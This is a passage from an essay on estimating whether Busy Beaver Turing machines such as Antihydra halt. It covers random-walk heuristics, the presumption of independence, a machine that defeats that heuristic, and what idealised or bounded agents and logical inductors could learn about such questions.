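Antihydra isn't random, because each number in its sequence determines the next. The calculation gives the share of random walks that would fall far enough, so someone would still have to prove that this sequence never does.

Proving that Antihydra never halts seems to be very hard. The numbers grow like powers of 3/2, and whether Antihydra halts depends on which of them are odd. A long-standing problem of Kurt Mahler's, also about powers of 3/2, remains unsolved. Even a proof that half of the numbers are odd in the long run wouldn't be enough, because Antihydra could still halt if there were an extremely long stretch with too many odd numbers beyond the part that people have simulated.

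Contributors call Antihydra "probviously" non-halting, using John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". But a careful forecaster shouldn't report the model's probability as her own, because the model could be wrong. If she did and Antihydra halted, she would lose more than 95 billion bits. Suppose she is 99% sure the model is reliable, and gives halting a 1% chance if it isn't. Her probability of halting is then about one in 10,000. She loses about 13 bits if Antihydra halts, and less than two ten-thousandths of a bit if it doesn't.

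Almost all of her remaining doubt is therefore about whether the model is right. Doubling the length of the simulation would probably square the tiny probability under the model, but would hardly change her own estimate.

### The presumption of independence

Mathematicians use similar arguments to judge many conjectures. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to state the principle behind them, which is to treat two quantities as independent unless there is a reason to think they are related. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), cites a 2012 argument in which Terence Tao used this principle to support the ABC conjecture, an open problem about the prime factors of numbers a, b and c with a + b = c. It also cites a similar argument for Fermat's Last Theorem that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam published in 1971, more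 than twenty years before Wiles proved the theorem.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how such an estimate works. We can split a million into two positive whole numbers in 500,000 ways. A number of about that size has roughly a 1 in 13.8 chance of being prime. If the two parts were independent, both would be prime in about 500,000/13.8², or roughly 2,600, of the splits.

But the two parts must be both even or both odd, because their sum is even. In half of the splits both parts are even, and almost none of these consist of two primes. In the other 250,000 both parts are odd, which doubles each part's chance of being prime. This raises the estimate to about 5,200, and the true count is 5,402. The estimate grows for larger numbers, so it would be very surprising if some enormous even number were not the sum of two primes.

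Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that would revise its estimates in this way when given a new argument. They distinguish this from running experiments or simulations. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can formalise the intuitively valid uses of the principle without also accepting spurious arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. A person who knew the argument about odd and even numbers but kept the estimate of 2,600 would fail this requirement, because she could tell it was too low.

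### A machine that defeats the presumption

One six-state machine shows how the principle can mislead. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LE_1LC1RA_---1LD_0RB1LF_1RD1LA_0LA0RD*, which takes its title from the machine's rule table, reduces its behaviour to a rule about remainders after division by 6:

| Current number | Next number |
|---|---|
| 6n | 12n + 3 |
| 6n + 1 | 12n + 6 |
| 6n + 2 | halt |
| 6n + 3 | 9n + 9 |
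| 6n + 4 | halt |
| 6n + 5 | 9n + 12 |

Two of the six remainders lead to a halt. If the remainders were random and independent, the machine would have a one in three chance of halting at each step. It would have a 0.03% chance of running for 20 steps without halting, and would be certain to halt eventually.

In fact it never halts. It starts at 3 and continues with 9, 18, 39, 63 and 99, all multiples of 3. Every rule that applies to a multiple of 3 produces another one, and the remainders 2 and 4 never occur among them. The multiples of 3 therefore form a closed set of the kind used in the proof of BB(5). In November 2024 mxdys gave a machine-checked proof that it never halts.

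A short simulation would have exposed this error, because the machine would have kept running while the odds against that grew. Antihydra's model has passed that kind of test for 275 billion steps. The model could still fail because of some unnoticed relation between the numbers that doesn't show up until much later. Blanchard and colleagues accept that all such arguments can be disputed, and mention machines of this kind as a warning.

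The principle doesn't always give a confident answer. For one six-state cryptid, a similar analysis gives a 2/5 chance of halting.

### What the exact agent could add

The number of six-state machines that halt determines which ones halt, so the exact agent, given feedback from a halting oracle, is guaranteed to lose few bits on them in total. For 33 billion machines, this number takes 35 bits, and recording its length takes about 10 more. With 300 bits allowed for instructions, as before, the agent would lose at most about 345 bits in total on all 33 billion questions.

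People are already close to that limit. If the collaboration's results are correct, someone who knows them loses nothing on the settled machines. If she gives each of the other 1,303 machines a 50% chance of halting, she loses 1,303 bits. If she could give 95% to one answer for each machine, and were right 95% of the time, she would lose about 370 bits. However, the agent's actual loss could be well below its limit, and the collaboration's results took many people years of work with computers.

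For Antihydra alone, the agent's advantage depends on what it has already learned. Suppose an oracle has revealed the answers for all the other machines, and the agent has only two predictors left. One predicts that no further machine halts. The other prints nothing until one more machine halts. If Antihydra runs forever, the second predictor never prints an answer, so the agent is certain of "never". If Antihydra halts, both predictors print an answer and the agent is undecided. Anyone who could read the agent's forecast could therefore tell whether Antihydra halts.

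The real mixture also contains programs that print "halts" without waiting, so its forecast would be harder to interpret. Without the earlier answers, the forecast would also depend heavily on the choice of universal machine.

### What computable agents could add

A bounded agent could use the random-walk argument too, since a short program can apply the rule and calculate q^(n+1). It could also run the simulation for longer than people have, but this would add little. Its best chance of improving on the human estimate would be to find a proof, or a relation between the numbers like the one someone found with the multiples of 3.

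The collaboration already works much like this. Its members write decision methods, give each a time limit and run them on every remaining machine. A bounded agent with more time could try more methods, including ones nobody has thought of, but searching for them would take as much computation as before. If it had only the existing methods and the random-walk argument, it would know nothing about Antihydra that people don't.

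A logical inductor could arrive at the random-walk model on its own. If no efficient method can predict which numbers in the sequence are odd, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 50% to "the nth number is odd".

If Antihydra runs forever but PA can't prove it, the logical inductor's probability that Antihydra halts stays above zero even in the limit. The machine's rule table takes at most 56 bits to write down, so the probability can't settle below a constant times 2^(−56) (about 10^(−17)). Unless the constant is extremely small, this probability stays far above the random model's 10^(−28,723,042,565), for much the same reason that the careful forecaster's does. But the inductor's guarantees put no bound on how long its probabilities take to become sensible, so they give no reason to prefer its current probability to the human estimate.

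### What feedback any of them could receive

Simulation can't show that Antihydra runs forever, so only a proof could confirm the expected answer. If the machine does halt, it will take at least another 137 billion applications of the rule, because the score falls by at most one point at a time.

People can get just as little feedback when they expect a machine to halt. BusyBeaverWiki's *1RB0LD_1RC1RA_1LD0RB_1LE1LA_1RF0RC_---1RE* describes a machine that repeatedly counts down to a point where it appears to have an even chance of halting. It has passed three such points without halting. Before the next one, it has to count down from a number with 39,991 digits, so nobody will see the result unless someone finds a shortcut.

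A person, a bounded agent and a logical inductor could all get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether the next number in Antihydra's sequence is odd. That feedback would test the random model, but no finite number of successes would show that the score never falls to −1.

They could also learn from halting questions that people have already settled, such as the 181 million about five-state machines. Short runs settled about 97% of those, so they are a poor guide to the cryptids. An agent could do very well on the five-state questions mainly by recognising loops.

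Famous conjectures are closer to Antihydra in difficulty, and they are occasionally settled, which shows whether people judged them correctly. One 744-state machine halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, and mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. In November 2026, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that Levent Alpöge had announced a proof he found with Claude, an AI model. The proof is 17 million lines long, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. If the proof stands, it settles whether the system in Koellner's example, whose consistency was unknown, is consistent, and the expectation that the 744-state machine never halts was correct.

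Together with Fermat's Last Theorem, this is some evidence that mathematicians judge such questions well. But two famous successes are weak evidence of how often they are right. Mathematicians also tend to prove the conjectures that current methods can reach, and Antihydra may not be one of them.
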